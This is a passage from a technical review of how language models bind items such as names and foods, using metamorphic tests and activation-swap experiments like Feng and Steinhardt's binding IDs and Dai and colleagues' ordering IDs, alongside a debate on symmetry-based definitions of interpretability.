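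"Third" still has three possible meanings. Two variants of the original text separate them. One begins "Early in the cold morning Alice eats the apple", which moves Bob's fact to tokens 11 to 14, where Alice's fact stands in the counterfactual. The other begins "Alice and Emma eat the apple", which makes Bob the third person named. With the quince in the counterfactual, each key predicts the following answer:

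| Original text | Third fact | Third name | Tokens 11–14 | The name "Alice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | plum | plum | plum | apple |
| First fact lengthened | plum | plum | pear | apple |
| First fact has two subjects | plum | pear | unclear | apple |

A model might instead locate a fact by its distance from the question, and lengthening the first fact doesn't change that distance for the others. Zhou also put filler between facts and before the question, and counted only cases in which order and distance predicted different foods and neither food was the original answer.

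The test must also show every person and every food equally often in every position, because a model may be biased toward figs or toward the first food in any list. Zhou rotates both, so each set of four names and four foods yields four orders of the facts and four pairings of people with foods. The question can switch from one fact to another in 12 ways, which gives 192 cases per set and 12,288 for 64 sets.

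Four controls help to interpret the result:

- **The text's own state.** The original run about Dave receives the query state that the same text produces for the question about Carol. If "plum" rarely follows, replacing the state at this layer can't redirect the answer, and a negative result there means nothing. Zhou calls the success rate of this control the ceiling.
- **A random change of the same size.** This shows how often mere disturbance produces each food.
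- **The question without the facts.** If a state from "What does Alice eat?" alone has the same effect, the effect doesn't depend on where any fact stood.
- **A state that should change nothing.** It comes from another text in which Dave is also fourth and also eats the fig. If the answer changes, the act of copying is itself doing damage.

The experimenter should choose the layer using names and foods that don't appear in the test, and fix the decision rule beforehand. Under a reasonable rule, the experimenter draws no conclusion about that layer if the text's own state fails to redirect most answers. Otherwise, the experimenter attributes the effect to the order of facts only if the model answers "plum" more often than any rival food in all three versions of the text, and more often than it does under the random change. The 95% interval for each of these differences must exclude zero. If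 two foods clearly exceed their rates under the random change, the experimenter reports a mixture.

Answers that match none of the foods count as failures, because dropping them would make a state that usually breaks the model look precise. The intervals should come from resampling whole sets of names and foods, as Zhou does, because the 192 cases built from one set are not independent. A clear result would still apply only to short lists. A list of four facts has only two middle positions, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed lists of up to 20 to examine how retrieval changes in the middle.

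### Should symmetry define interpretability?

So far, symmetry has been a way to test hypotheses about a network. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that it should also define what it means for people to understand a model. They write that existing definitions don't explain how to check whether a model is interpretable or how to build one that is, and they propose four symmetries.

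The first, inference equivariance, requires that a user can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's terms and then predicting must give the same result as running the model and then translating its output. Barbiero and colleagues regard this as "essential (but not enough)". In binding, for example, one user might believe that a model looks up names, and another that it counts facts. Both would predict every correct answer, though at least one would be wrong about how the model works.

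The other three symmetries add conditions on what happens between input and output. Information invariance requires an intermediate summary that keeps everything relevant to the output and discards the rest. The summary also makes checking feasible by reducing the number of cases, since even a 10-by-10 black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. Concept-closure invariance requires the model's variables to mean what they mean to the user, so that "red" applies to the same objects for both. Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about. A model that computes "one or the other but not both" would fail this condition for a student who can only reason about weighted sums, but pass for a researcher who can reason about a wider range of functions.

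Barbiero and colleagues anticipate the objection that symmetries may not capture everything people mean by interpretability. They answer that researchers can add new symmetries as they identify new properties.

Joshi and colleagues accept that symmetries are useful for stating the changes under which an explanation should still hold, but they raise two problems. The proposal doesn't explain how violating a symmetry leads to a concrete failure in existing methods. Preferring symmetries that people find natural also risks a "streetlight effect", in which researchers search where it is easiest and overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour but doesn't respect the chosen symmetries.

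A network might bind facts at the ends of a list by order of mention and facts in the middle by name. No single simple σ would then describe how its state responds to reordering. A researcher who required one might wrongly conclude that the network has no systematic key, even though it uses two keys and a rule for choosing between them.

In a follow-up, *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) allow for such structure. They reduce the symmetries to three and add a "residual", a separate component for information that the interpretable part of a model can't capture. They train the two parts so that the residual can't influence what the interpretable part learns. They acknowledge that their symmetries may not be exhaustive.

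Barbiero and colleagues' own experiment suggests that much can end up in the residual. They trained small language models to predict the next token through 623 concepts that people can name. With the concepts alone, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding a residual closed most of the gap. They take this as evidence that a model can be both interpretable and accurate. It also means that much of what made the predictions good lay outside the part that satisfied the symmetries, as one would expect from the streetlight objection.

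A test of binding does not need a definition of interpretability, only transformations that affect the rival keys differently. But the choice of transformations limits what the test can find. If every renaming replaces a woman's name with another woman's and a man's with another man's, a key such as "the man" never changes, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the network's binding does not depend on who the people are. This risk is real because, in Zhou's two-fact texts, part of the internal state varied with whether a woman or a man came first.

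## What outputs reveal when inputs are reordered, renamed or reworded

Most tests of language models use only inputs and outputs. A correct answer is consistent with every key the model might use to look up a fact, such as a name or a position, so the evidence about binding has to come from errors. An error after a change to the input is evidence against the keys that the change left the same, provided the error arose in the lookup and not in another part of the task. For example, moving Bob's fact should not affect a model that finds it by his name, so an error after the move is evidence against lookup by name. Similarly, an error after Bob is renamed Dan is evidence against lookup by position.

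### Metamorphic tests at scale

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 earlier papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The models had four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating the sentiment of a text, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. On average, the models' outputs violated the relation being tested in 18% of tests. The table shows the relations closest to binding.

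| Change to the input | Required effect on the output | Tasks | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | all four | 10% |
| Sentences shuffled | none | questions, relations | 14% |
| Active and passive exchanged | none | all but sentiment | 15% |
| Text paraphrased | none | all four | 17% |
| Words replaced by others of the same category | none | all four | 37% |
| Two entities swapped, symmetrical relation | none | relations | 6% |
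| Two entities swapped, asymmetrical relation | opposite relation | relations | 80% |

The first row is a control. Sending a model exactly the same text twice produced a violation 10% of the time, so a rate of 14% or 15% is weak evidence that the change did any harm. The shuffling result is weaker still, because it comes only from questions, where the average failure rate was 12%, and relations, where it was 32%. When Cho and colleagues reran every failed test nine times, only 28% failed in all ten runs.

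The 80% in the last row is far too high to be due to chance variation. If Ann is Pete's mother, a model asked for Pete's relation to Ann should answer "child". A model would fail this test if it extracts the motherhood relation from the text but not who is whose mother, or if it represents the roles correctly but ignores the order in which the question names the two people. Only the first is a failure of binding, and the rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

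Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which describes the testing tool, reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Many false alarms came from changes that altered the text too much, such as a "misspelling" that turned "capital" into "apitpul". Others came from the program that compared the outputs, which could count "son" and "successor" as different answers about Charles I and Charles II, though both are true. Passes were also unreliable, since in about 27% of all tests the relation held although the model's original answer was wrong.

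One of the real faults looks like a binding error. GPT-4o read that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and had to say, from this text alone, which features glaciers form. It correctly answered "unknown". After the tool added random spaces to the text, it answered "cirque", confusing the place where a glacier forms with something a glacier forms. Extra spaces can shift token positions, but they can also split words into unfamiliar pieces, so the error doesn't show that the model binds information by token position.

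### How often the changed inputs are valid

A violation means little if the edit also changed the correct answer. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They tested small classifiers (up to about half a billion parameters) that sort film reviews, news stories and software issues. Their method masks each word in turn to find those that most affect the classifier's decision. A larger language model then rewrites the text, either weakening an influential word or adding a distracting one. For comparison, they used crude rules that delete or insert a word.

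Human raters examined 383 of the changed texts and counted a text as valid only if it kept its original label and read naturally.

| How the text was changed | Valid according to human raters |
|---|---|
| Language model weakens a word | 74.1% |
| Language model inserts a distraction | 41.3% |
| Rule inserts a word at the start | 23.9% |
| Rule deletes a word | 19.3% |
| Rule inserts a word at random | 8.6% |

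Invalid texts can make a model look much more fragile than it is. On film reviews, deleting influential words changed one classifier's decision in 17.57% of cases. After an automatic filter removed texts that had changed meaning or become unnatural, the figure was 1.71%. The filter still let through too many texts produced by the crude rules, including 31.4% of the random insertions. Some rewrites are also debatable. One of Chen and Besenk's examples adds "albeit terrible" to a review that praises a film's fresh perspective, and a reader could fairly call the result negative.

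The explanations contributed less than the title suggests. When the language model weakened the most influential word, 4.63% of the texts passed the filter and changed the decision, compared with 3.91% when it weakened a random word. Most of the advantage over crude deletion came from the quality of the rewriting. Tests of binding can avoid much of this trouble by using templates, because swapping two short sentences clearly doesn't change what Bob eats.

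### Reordering facts and premises

If a model fails after facts are reordered, that is evidence that it doesn't retrieve them only by name or only by referent, because neither changes when a fact moves. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Chi and colleagues found that models reasoned best when the premises came in the order a proof would use them, and that other orders could lower accuracy by more than 30%.

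Newer models are more consistent, but reordering still changes some of their answers. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote reasoning problems in formal logic, changed the formulas using rules that preserve what follows from them, and had a language model translate the results into English. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Reordering the premises changed the verdict in 14.8% of cases on average, ranging from 8.5% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 21% for DeepSeek Reasoner.

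*LGMT* has no direct control for the effect of order, because all 20 of its relations change the problem in some way. But adding an irrelevant premise changed 14.8% of verdicts, and repeating an existing premise changed 15.9%. Reordering changed no more verdicts than either, which suggests that much of its effect is due to general instability rather than to order itself.

Average accuracy can also hide order effects. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models lists of comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. Reshuffling the comparisons changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. This small change is not strong evidence against binding by order, because the original lists were already in random order. Replacing one random order with another should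 leave average accuracy almost the same even in a model that is very sensitive to order. To detect that sensitivity, the tester has to compare the two answers to each problem. For example, GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original versions and 72% on versions that were both reshuffled and reworded, yet it got exactly one of the two right on about a third of the problems.

A real drop in performance after reordering still has at least three possible causes. The model may bind information by order and miscount the positions. It may favour items near the end of the text, regardless of the question. Or the new order may make the reasoning harder, because a premise now comes before the one needed to understand it.

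Several results suggest that reordering affects how hard the reasoning is. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested models on program-generated problems with the clauses in their original order and with the clauses shuffled. Order mattered for every type of problem, but for one type shuffling improved performance. The proposed explanation is that neighbouring clauses had formed a misleading pattern, which shuffling broke up. If shuffling only made a model lose count of the facts, its performance would not be expected to improve. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reversing the premises made most of the models tested less likely to commit certain fallacies, as it does with people.

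A general preference for late items doesn't explain every result either. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could draw conclusions from rules that allow exceptions. On one form of inference, the GPT-4o models did better when the premise about a specific case came first, while the GPT-4 Turbo models did worse. Any preference for one end of the text would therefore have to differ between closely related models.

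Order can affect even tasks that involve no binding. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models can tell if a set contains a given item, which doesn't require pairing one thing with another. Llama 3.3 70B correctly judged that the set of hearts, clubs and spades does not contain "East", but got it wrong when spades and clubs were swapped. Although such inconsistencies affected only a few percent of questions, they show that an order effect alone is not evidence about a binding key.

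The wrong answers can help identify the cause. Miscounting tends to produce a neighbouring person's food, whereas a preference for late items should produce the last person's food, whoever the question is about. If the model struggles with the reasoning, it should make few errors on a direct question such as "What does Bob eat?", however the list is ordered, and errors should appear when the answer takes several steps. Even then, the tester must allow for the trouble models have with the middle of long lists.

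### Reordering answer options

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to bind each letter to its option. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, draws on a distinction between two effects of reordering the options. Positional bias is a preference for a place, such as the first option. Permutation sensitivity is any change in the probability the model gives to the same option content when the order changes.

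The four options in a multiple-choice question can appear in 24 orders. A model that always answers "A" is right in six of them, so its average accuracy is 25%, but it never gets a question right in all 24. Another model might choose the same wrong option in every order, making it consistent but always wrong. The tester therefore needs separate figures for average accuracy, correctness in every order, and consistency regardless of correctness.

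An error after such a reordering is evidence that the content of the options isn't the only thing guiding the model's choice. The error alone doesn't show whether the model favoured a position, favoured a letter, or chose the right option but reported the wrong letter. Listing the options with their letters out of order, with "C. pear" at the top, would separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter. If the model were asked for the option's text instead of its letter, it wouldn't need to bind the text to the letter.

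### Renaming people, numbers and functions

Renaming does not change order of mention, arbitrary tags or pointers, so errors after renaming are evidence that these do not fully explain how a model works. The best-known test, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy varied between sets of versions, and changing the numbers lowered it more than changing the names. This difference matters for binding because new numbers can make the calculation harder, while new names leave it unchanged. Either change can also expose a model that had memorised the original problem.

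Swapping the names of functions in a computer program is a sharper test, because it keeps the words and changes what they refer to. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues began Python programs with a line that swaps the names of two built-in functions, such as "len", which measures length, and "print", which displays text. After that line, a correct program has to use each name in place of the other. The models tended to continue the programs as if the line were not there, and some became more confident in the wrong continuation as they grew larger. These errors are evidence against binding by referent, because what the models had learned about a word in training outweighed what the text had just assigned to it.

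Among the newer models in *LGMT*, renaming changed about twice as many verdicts as reordering. Renaming the individuals in a problem changed 32.1% of verdicts, and renaming properties and relations changed 34.0%. If these figures reflected only how models look up facts, they would suggest that current models depend much more on words than on order.

But the renaming often removed the words' ordinary meaning as well as their identity, for example by turning "social media application" into "property P". In one case, a model correctly judged a conclusion about a text-summarisation program to be true, then answered "unknown" when abstract symbols replaced the terms. It may have bound the facts correctly both times but relied on the familiar words to draw the conclusion. Replacing "Bob" with "Dan" would be a cleaner test, because the two names are about equally familiar.

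False alarms seem to be less of a problem in *LGMT* than in Cho and colleagues' tests. Zhou and colleagues examined a sample of 360 violations from *LGMT* and found only five that came from a faulty translation or a misread output. However, people checked only the 54 cases that another language model had flagged, so the count leaves out any faults that model missed.

Models can sometimes handle unfamiliar words. Jiang and Zhai also replaced the relation words in their lists, and with invented comparative terms, the model Qwen3.5-27B still answered about 87% of questions correctly. With invented words for directions, accuracy on the reworded versions fell to about 55%, close to guessing, even when the prompt explained how the new words related to each other. Accuracy could also fall with familiar words. GPT-4.1's dropped from 93.1% to 70.9% when "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and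 "behind". It answered "yes" to 78% of these questions, although "yes" was correct for only half of them. Judged by accuracy alone, this bias could have been mistaken for a failure to track who stood where.

### Rewording the same fact

"Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is behind Amy" describe the same arrangement with the names in opposite order. Rewriting the comparisons this way lowered accuracy beyond the effect of reshuffling, by 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

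These errors are evidence against a key made up only of the people and their roles, since the rewording changes neither. They fit a model that depends partly on which name comes first in a sentence. In the original wording, the person at the front of the line appears in only one comparison, always as the first name. A model could use this cue to answer without working through the line, but the rewording makes the cue misleading. A less interesting possibility is that the model has to convert "behind" into "in front of" before it can compare the statements, and sometimes gets the conversion wrong.

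Letting a model reason before it answers removes most of the errors. GPT-5.4 without reasoning solved 77.1% of the original problems. With high reasoning effort, it solved 99.9% of the originals and 99.4% of the reworded versions, with lines of up to 1,024 people. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the original wording but only 65% on the rewording, although those texts also differed in other ways.

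Outputs are a poorer guide to binding in newer models that reason in writing, because such a model can restate the facts in a convenient order, or rewrite each "behind" statement as an "in front of" statement, before it looks anything up. It may then pass every reordering and rewording test while using a lookup key that would fail without those extra steps.

### Tests that combine several inputs

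The tests so far change one input and compare two outputs, but some properties only show up when a tester combines several inputs. *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (Manino, Rozanova and colleagues, 2022) begins with pairs of film reviews. If a model rates one review as more positive than another, adding the same neutral sentence to both should not reverse their order. The 10,605 reviews give more than 112 million pairs to test, none of which need labels. The sentiment model tested was fairly consistent, with violations in 4.5% to 10% of pairs, depending on the added sentence.

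They also tested transitivity with sets of three words. If a model judges that the first word is a synonym of the second, and the second of the third, it should also judge that the first is a synonym of the third. The judgments broke this rule in 61% to 81% of cases, depending on the language. The corresponding test for categories and their members, such as "tree" and "pine", gave similar results.

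The transitivity figures show only that the model's judgements are inconsistent with one another. Manino and colleagues drew the words at random and kept the sets in which the model accepted the first two links. Few random pairs are really synonyms, so many of those links were probably mistakes, and rejecting the third may have been the model's only correct judgement. Transitivity can also fail for real synonyms. "Shore" is close in meaning to "bank", and "bank" to "lender", but a shore is not a lender.

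The same approach works for binding. If Alice, Bob and Carol each eat a different food, a tester can ask about all three and check that the answers differ, without knowing who eats what. A model that always returns the last food fails this test, but one that consistently gives each person the next person's food still passes.

Consistency checks are most useful when a model is better at a task than the people judging it. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied them to chess programs, whose evaluations even a grandmaster may be unable to correct. If we mirror a position and exchange the colours, including whose turn it is, the player to move has the same prospects as before. If there are no pawns or castling rights, rotating the board also leaves the position's value unchanged. Fluri and colleagues found that a strong program gave some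 equivalent positions opposing evaluations.

The researchers found similar contradictions where the right answer was unknown for other reasons. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get worse over time, which a record cannot do. A model acting as a judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

If a program evaluates a rotated board differently, it must be using the particular squares as well as the relations between the pieces. Like an error that appears when a fact moves to new token positions, this difference is evidence against a purely relational key. But the squares may have affected the program's search or final evaluation rather than how it tracks which piece stands where.

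### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Passing all these tests may not show that a model's representations are systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn called a mind systematic if being able to understand "John loves Mary" guarantees that it can also understand "Mary loves John", and they explained this by the structure of its representations. Vegner and colleagues argue that most machine-learning benchmarks test only whether behaviour is systematic, but that researchers often treat the results as evidence about representations.

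Success on a task is not evidence of structured representations if a shortcut can solve the task. Failure can also make a network seem less capable than it is. Certain networks did poorly on new sentence structures in COGS, a benchmark in which models translate sentences into logical formulas. The same networks did much better on a revised version that removed irrelevant symbols and other accidental difficulties without changing the meaning of the formulas.

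A model with systematic representations may still fail a well-designed task because of a later stage of processing. Vegner and colleagues compare this to a child who knows that a hidden toy still exists but is too distracted to look for it. Success is better evidence than failure, but showing that the representations are systematic still requires examining them. Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that success requires systematic representations, but that is the claim in dispute, so using it to interpret the result would be circular.

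One of their examples shows that a network can predict very well while representing its domain badly. A transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan predicted the next turn extremely well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible roads. When researchers forced it to take detours, far fewer of its routes were valid. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, also found a limit to behavioural evidence. Their networks passed behavioural tests of whether concepts are modular and reusable, but the tests did not establish what caused the behaviour. They concluded that finding the cause would require new ways to analyse internal states.

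Early evidence from models' internal states suggests that a model can give the same answer to reordered inputs without representing them the same way. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) tested 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on problems such as finding G(F(3)) when F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 are listed among distracting rules. Each of the 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orders. Tao averaged each model's internal states over the whole prompt and measured how far apart the different orders were, relative to the variation between problems in the same order.

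More accurate models represented different orders of the rules more distinctly, although one might expect them to ignore order. The rank correlations between accuracy and distinctness were 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three versions of the task, and the weakest was no longer statistically significant after Tao controlled for model size. The correlations don't show that the models used the order to find their answers, because a representation averaged over the whole prompt can contain traces of order that never affect the output.

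## Swapping internal states to find the tags that tie items together

An experimenter can alter a model's internal states to create situations that no text would produce. In "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", for example, the experimenter can change only what links "pear" to "Bob" and leave the words as they are. If the model's answers then change as predicted, it was using that link. Feng and Steinhardt used such swaps to look for the arbitrary tags they call binding IDs.

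### Replacing states and moving them

Most of the experiments used the model LLaMA-30B and short texts about where two people live. In one text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model is asked which city Bob lives in, and the correct answer is "Bangkok". The hypothesis is that the model gives the first pair tag 1 and the second pair tag 2, regardless of which people and countries the pairs contain. The state at "Bob" would then contain the name and tag 2, and the state at "Thailand" would contain the country and tag 2. To answer the question, the model would find the country that has Bob's tag.

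This hypothesis predicts factorizability, meaning that each state holds everything the model uses about its own item and nothing it uses about the others. Suppose another text begins "Carol lives in the capital city of Italy". Copying the state at "Italy" over the state at "France" should change the answer about Alice from "Paris" to "Rome" and leave the answer about Bob at "Bangkok". The answer about Alice would then be equivariant under the change, and the answer about Bob would be invariant. In a normal run, a change at "France" would also affect the later states at "Bob" and "Thailand", so Feng and Steinhardt held those states fixed.

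The results matched the prediction for both countries and names. After replacing both states of a pair, the model gave the new country's capital for the new person. It had no clear preference among the answers for the person whose state had been removed.

The other prediction is position independence, meaning that if the model matches tags, the states' positions should not matter. Feng and Steinhardt could test this because their models use rotary position encodings, which affect how a layer compares two tokens but never enter the residual stream. This let them change a token's apparent position without altering its state. They moved the two names past each other, one token at a time, until they had swapped positions, and then did the same with the countries. If the model found facts by token position, a full swap would reverse its answers.

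Exchanging the names had almost no effect. Exchanging the countries had a small effect, because the country moved later in the text became somewhat more likely as an answer, whoever the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias, probably due to rotary encodings weakening attention to distant tokens. That seems right, since a change that favours Thailand equally for Alice and Bob carries no information about which of them lives there. Feng and Steinhardt correct for the bias by subtracting the median score that the country in each position receives across all texts and questions.

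### Exchanging two tags

To alter a tag and nothing else, the experimenter has to know how the state combines it with the item. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model simply adds them:

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

Here Γ(a, k) is the state at item a with tag k, f(a) is the part that represents the item, and b(k) is the part that represents the tag. Names and countries each have their own f and b.

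Researchers can't observe b(k) directly, but they can estimate the difference between two tags by averaging. If the same countries appear equally often in first and second place, the item parts have the same average in both places. Subtracting the average first-place state from the average second-place state then leaves b(2) − b(1). Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples.

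Real states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to work through a swap. Let f(apple) = (2, 1), f(pear) = (1, 3), b(1) = (1, 0) and b(2) = (0, 4). The possible states are:

| Item | First in the text | Second in the text |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (3, 1) | (2, 5) |
| pear | (2, 3) | (1, 7) |
| Average | (2.5, 2) | (1.5, 6) |

The averages differ by (−1, 4), which equals b(2) − b(1). In "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", the state at "apple" is (3, 1) and the state at "pear" is (1, 7). Adding (−1, 4) at "apple" gives (2, 5), an apple with tag 2. Subtracting (−1, 4) at "pear" gives (2, 3), a pear with tag 1. Bob still has tag 2, so the model should now answer that Bob eats the apple. If the experimenter also exchanges the tags on the two names, Bob has tag 1, so the model should again answer that he eats the pear.

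The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still answered according to the original text.

| Change to the states | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries' tags exchanged | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People's tags exchanged | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both exchanged | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors, countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors, people | 0.98 | 1.00 |
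| Random vectors, both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The random vectors had the same length as the estimated differences, so the size of the change does not explain the reversals. General damage to the states does not explain them either, because a second swap restored the answers, and more damage would have made them worse.

Feng and Steinhardt also used texts with three pairs and rotated the tags among them. On most of their tasks, the models' answers rotated in the same way, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

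The model can also reason from the altered pairing. A harder task adds facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan", and the model must name the colour someone likes. LLaMA-65B answered 73% of these questions correctly for the first person and 79% for the second. Swapping one kind of tag reduced both figures to 24–28%, and swapping both kinds brought them back to 71% and 77%.

The method works less well if a model does not store its tags by simple addition. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (2026), which uses similar averages, warns that the averages may underestimate the mechanism in that case. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a model has no tags.

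### A task with direct binding

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which the tag hypothesis fails. The model had to classify a film review by choosing a letter from options listed before the review. One text listed "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive", while the other listed "A: Negative" and then "C: Positive". LLaMA-30B could not do this task, so they used Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions.

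Copying in the other text's states at the end of each option word and at the space after it was enough to switch almost all the answers to that text's letters. "Negative" comes first in both lists, so if its state had contained only the option and tag 1, copying it would have changed nothing. The copied tokens were identical in the two texts, so their states must have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

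It is unclear why the model used direct binding here. The answer letter comes before "Negative", the word that leads to it, so the state at "Negative" can include the letter. But the answer also comes first in their texts about coloured shapes, such as "The square is green", where the question asks which shape is green. Tags from those texts still worked fairly well when inserted into the texts about capitals. The difference could also be due to the model, since they did not test Tulu-13B and LLaMA-30B on the same task.

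### Searching for components by their effects

Feng and Steinhardt chose in advance which states to alter. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, instead used an optimisation procedure to search for the components of LLaMA-13B that retrieve a variable's value in simple arithmetic. They specified only what those components should do.

Each desideratum, or requirement, consists of examples with an original input, an alternate input and a target output. The model should produce the target when the chosen components take their activations from the alternate input and everything else comes from the original. Suppose the original gives x = 52 and y = 21 and asks for x + y, which is 73. Davies and colleagues set two requirements:

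- **Value dependence:** If the alternate gives x = 32, the output should change to 53.
- **Operation invariance:** If the alternate asks for x − y, the output should remain 73, because the value of x is the same.

The procedure gives each component a weight w between 0 and 1 and replaces its activation with w·v + (1 − w)·v′, where v comes from the original input and v′ from the alternate. It trains the weights to meet the requirements, with a penalty that keeps the number of replaced components small, then rounds each weight to 0 or 1. The candidates were all 1,640 attention heads and MLPs, the two kinds of component in a transformer layer. Davies and colleagues replaced only what these components add at the last token and checked only the first digit of each answer.

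| Requirements used in the search | Output follows the new value | Output ignores the new operation |
|---|---|---|
| No components replaced | 18% | 91% |
| Value dependence only | 93% | 11% |
| Both | 84% | 82% |

When the search required only value dependence, it selected ten MLPs, mostly in late layers. These probably write the finished result, which also changes when x changes. With both requirements, it selected nine attention heads and one MLP, mostly in the middle of the network. The same ten components did well on multiplication, which the search had not used. The output followed the new value in 84% of cases and was unaffected by a change between addition and multiplication in 91%.

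The first requirement changes the value of x and the second changes the operation. Neither separates the name "x" from its place in the text, so neither shows how the model finds x.

### What the tag encodes

To estimate their tags, Feng and Steinhardt averaged states by place in the text. If the model had assigned tags at random in each text, the average tag would have been the same in first and second place, and the swap would have had no effect. The tags must therefore vary at least partly with place, which could mean order of mention or token position.

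One of their transfer tests supports the order explanation. They removed the tag differences from texts with three pairs and inserted replacements. Accuracy was 88% with differences estimated from the original wording. It was 87% with differences estimated from texts of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", even though the tokens are in quite different positions. Random vectors gave 31%, about chance.

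In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for order more directly. Their texts had seven pairs, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". They recorded the state at the box's name in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, one direction ordered the boxes from first-mentioned to last. They call the information along this direction an ordering ID.

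They then pushed the state for Box Z along that direction in equal steps. The seven items in the text were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Without a push, the model answered "coffee". After one to six steps, it answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". Dai and colleagues explain the repeated "map" and skipped "coat" by saying that each place in the order covers a range along the direction, so a step can fall short of the next range or jump over it. This fits an earlier finding by Feng and Steinhardt that mixtures of two tags also work as tags, provided the tags on different pairs are far enough apart.

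In the unmodified texts, later boxes also have higher token positions, so Dai and colleagues separated order from token position in several ways. When they put phrases of different lengths before the first fact, a box's value along the direction correlated strongly with its order but hardly at all with the length of the phrase. They also inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first fact, which moved the second fact beyond the point where the original text ended. A step along the direction still led to the second fact, whereas a step that meant "a few tokens later" would have led to an "ah".

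The model seems to number items whether or not they form a fact, and can then bind them by matching the numbers. The ordering ID therefore does not itself indicate that two items belong together. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts to mention objects and boxes without linking them, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E", the orders of the objects and boxes still matched closely along the direction. The study examined only the states in the question, so it doesn't show how the model forms these numbers while reading the facts.

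### Several facts about one person

If a text says that Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, a single number for each person is not enough to distinguish the two cities' relations to Sean. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) proposes that the state at each city contains two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. Together they identify a cell in a grid, such as the cell for the second person and the first relation.

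The texts were short stories with three people or objects and four relations. A linear map could recover both numbers almost perfectly from the states in a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, using only two to five dimensions. When the researchers moved the state at a city across this grid, the model's score for that city was highest in its own cell and fell smoothly outside it. Disturbing the states within these dimensions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing random dimensions had little effect.

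The states seem to encode order rather than exact numbers, because a linear map could also recover the places, though slightly less well, when the researchers labelled them 1, 5, 30 and 100.

The evidence that the first number records order is good, because the names vary from text to text. It is less clear whether the relation number records order or meaning. Dai and colleagues interpret it as the order in which the text introduces the relations. They tested this by shuffling the facts about the second and third person. A map fitted to the shuffled texts still predicted the numbers in the original texts well (R² of about 0.8), and the reverse also held. But in their sample texts the relations always first appear in the same order, for example birthplace, current city, loved city and disliked city, so the number could represent what the relation means. Their finding that relations with similar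 meanings, such as hating and disliking a job, had states close together in the grid also suggests this.

### Following a tag to the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model gets from ordering IDs to an answer. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B answered 95% of such questions correctly, and each experiment used 80 pairs of stories whose questions it had answered correctly.

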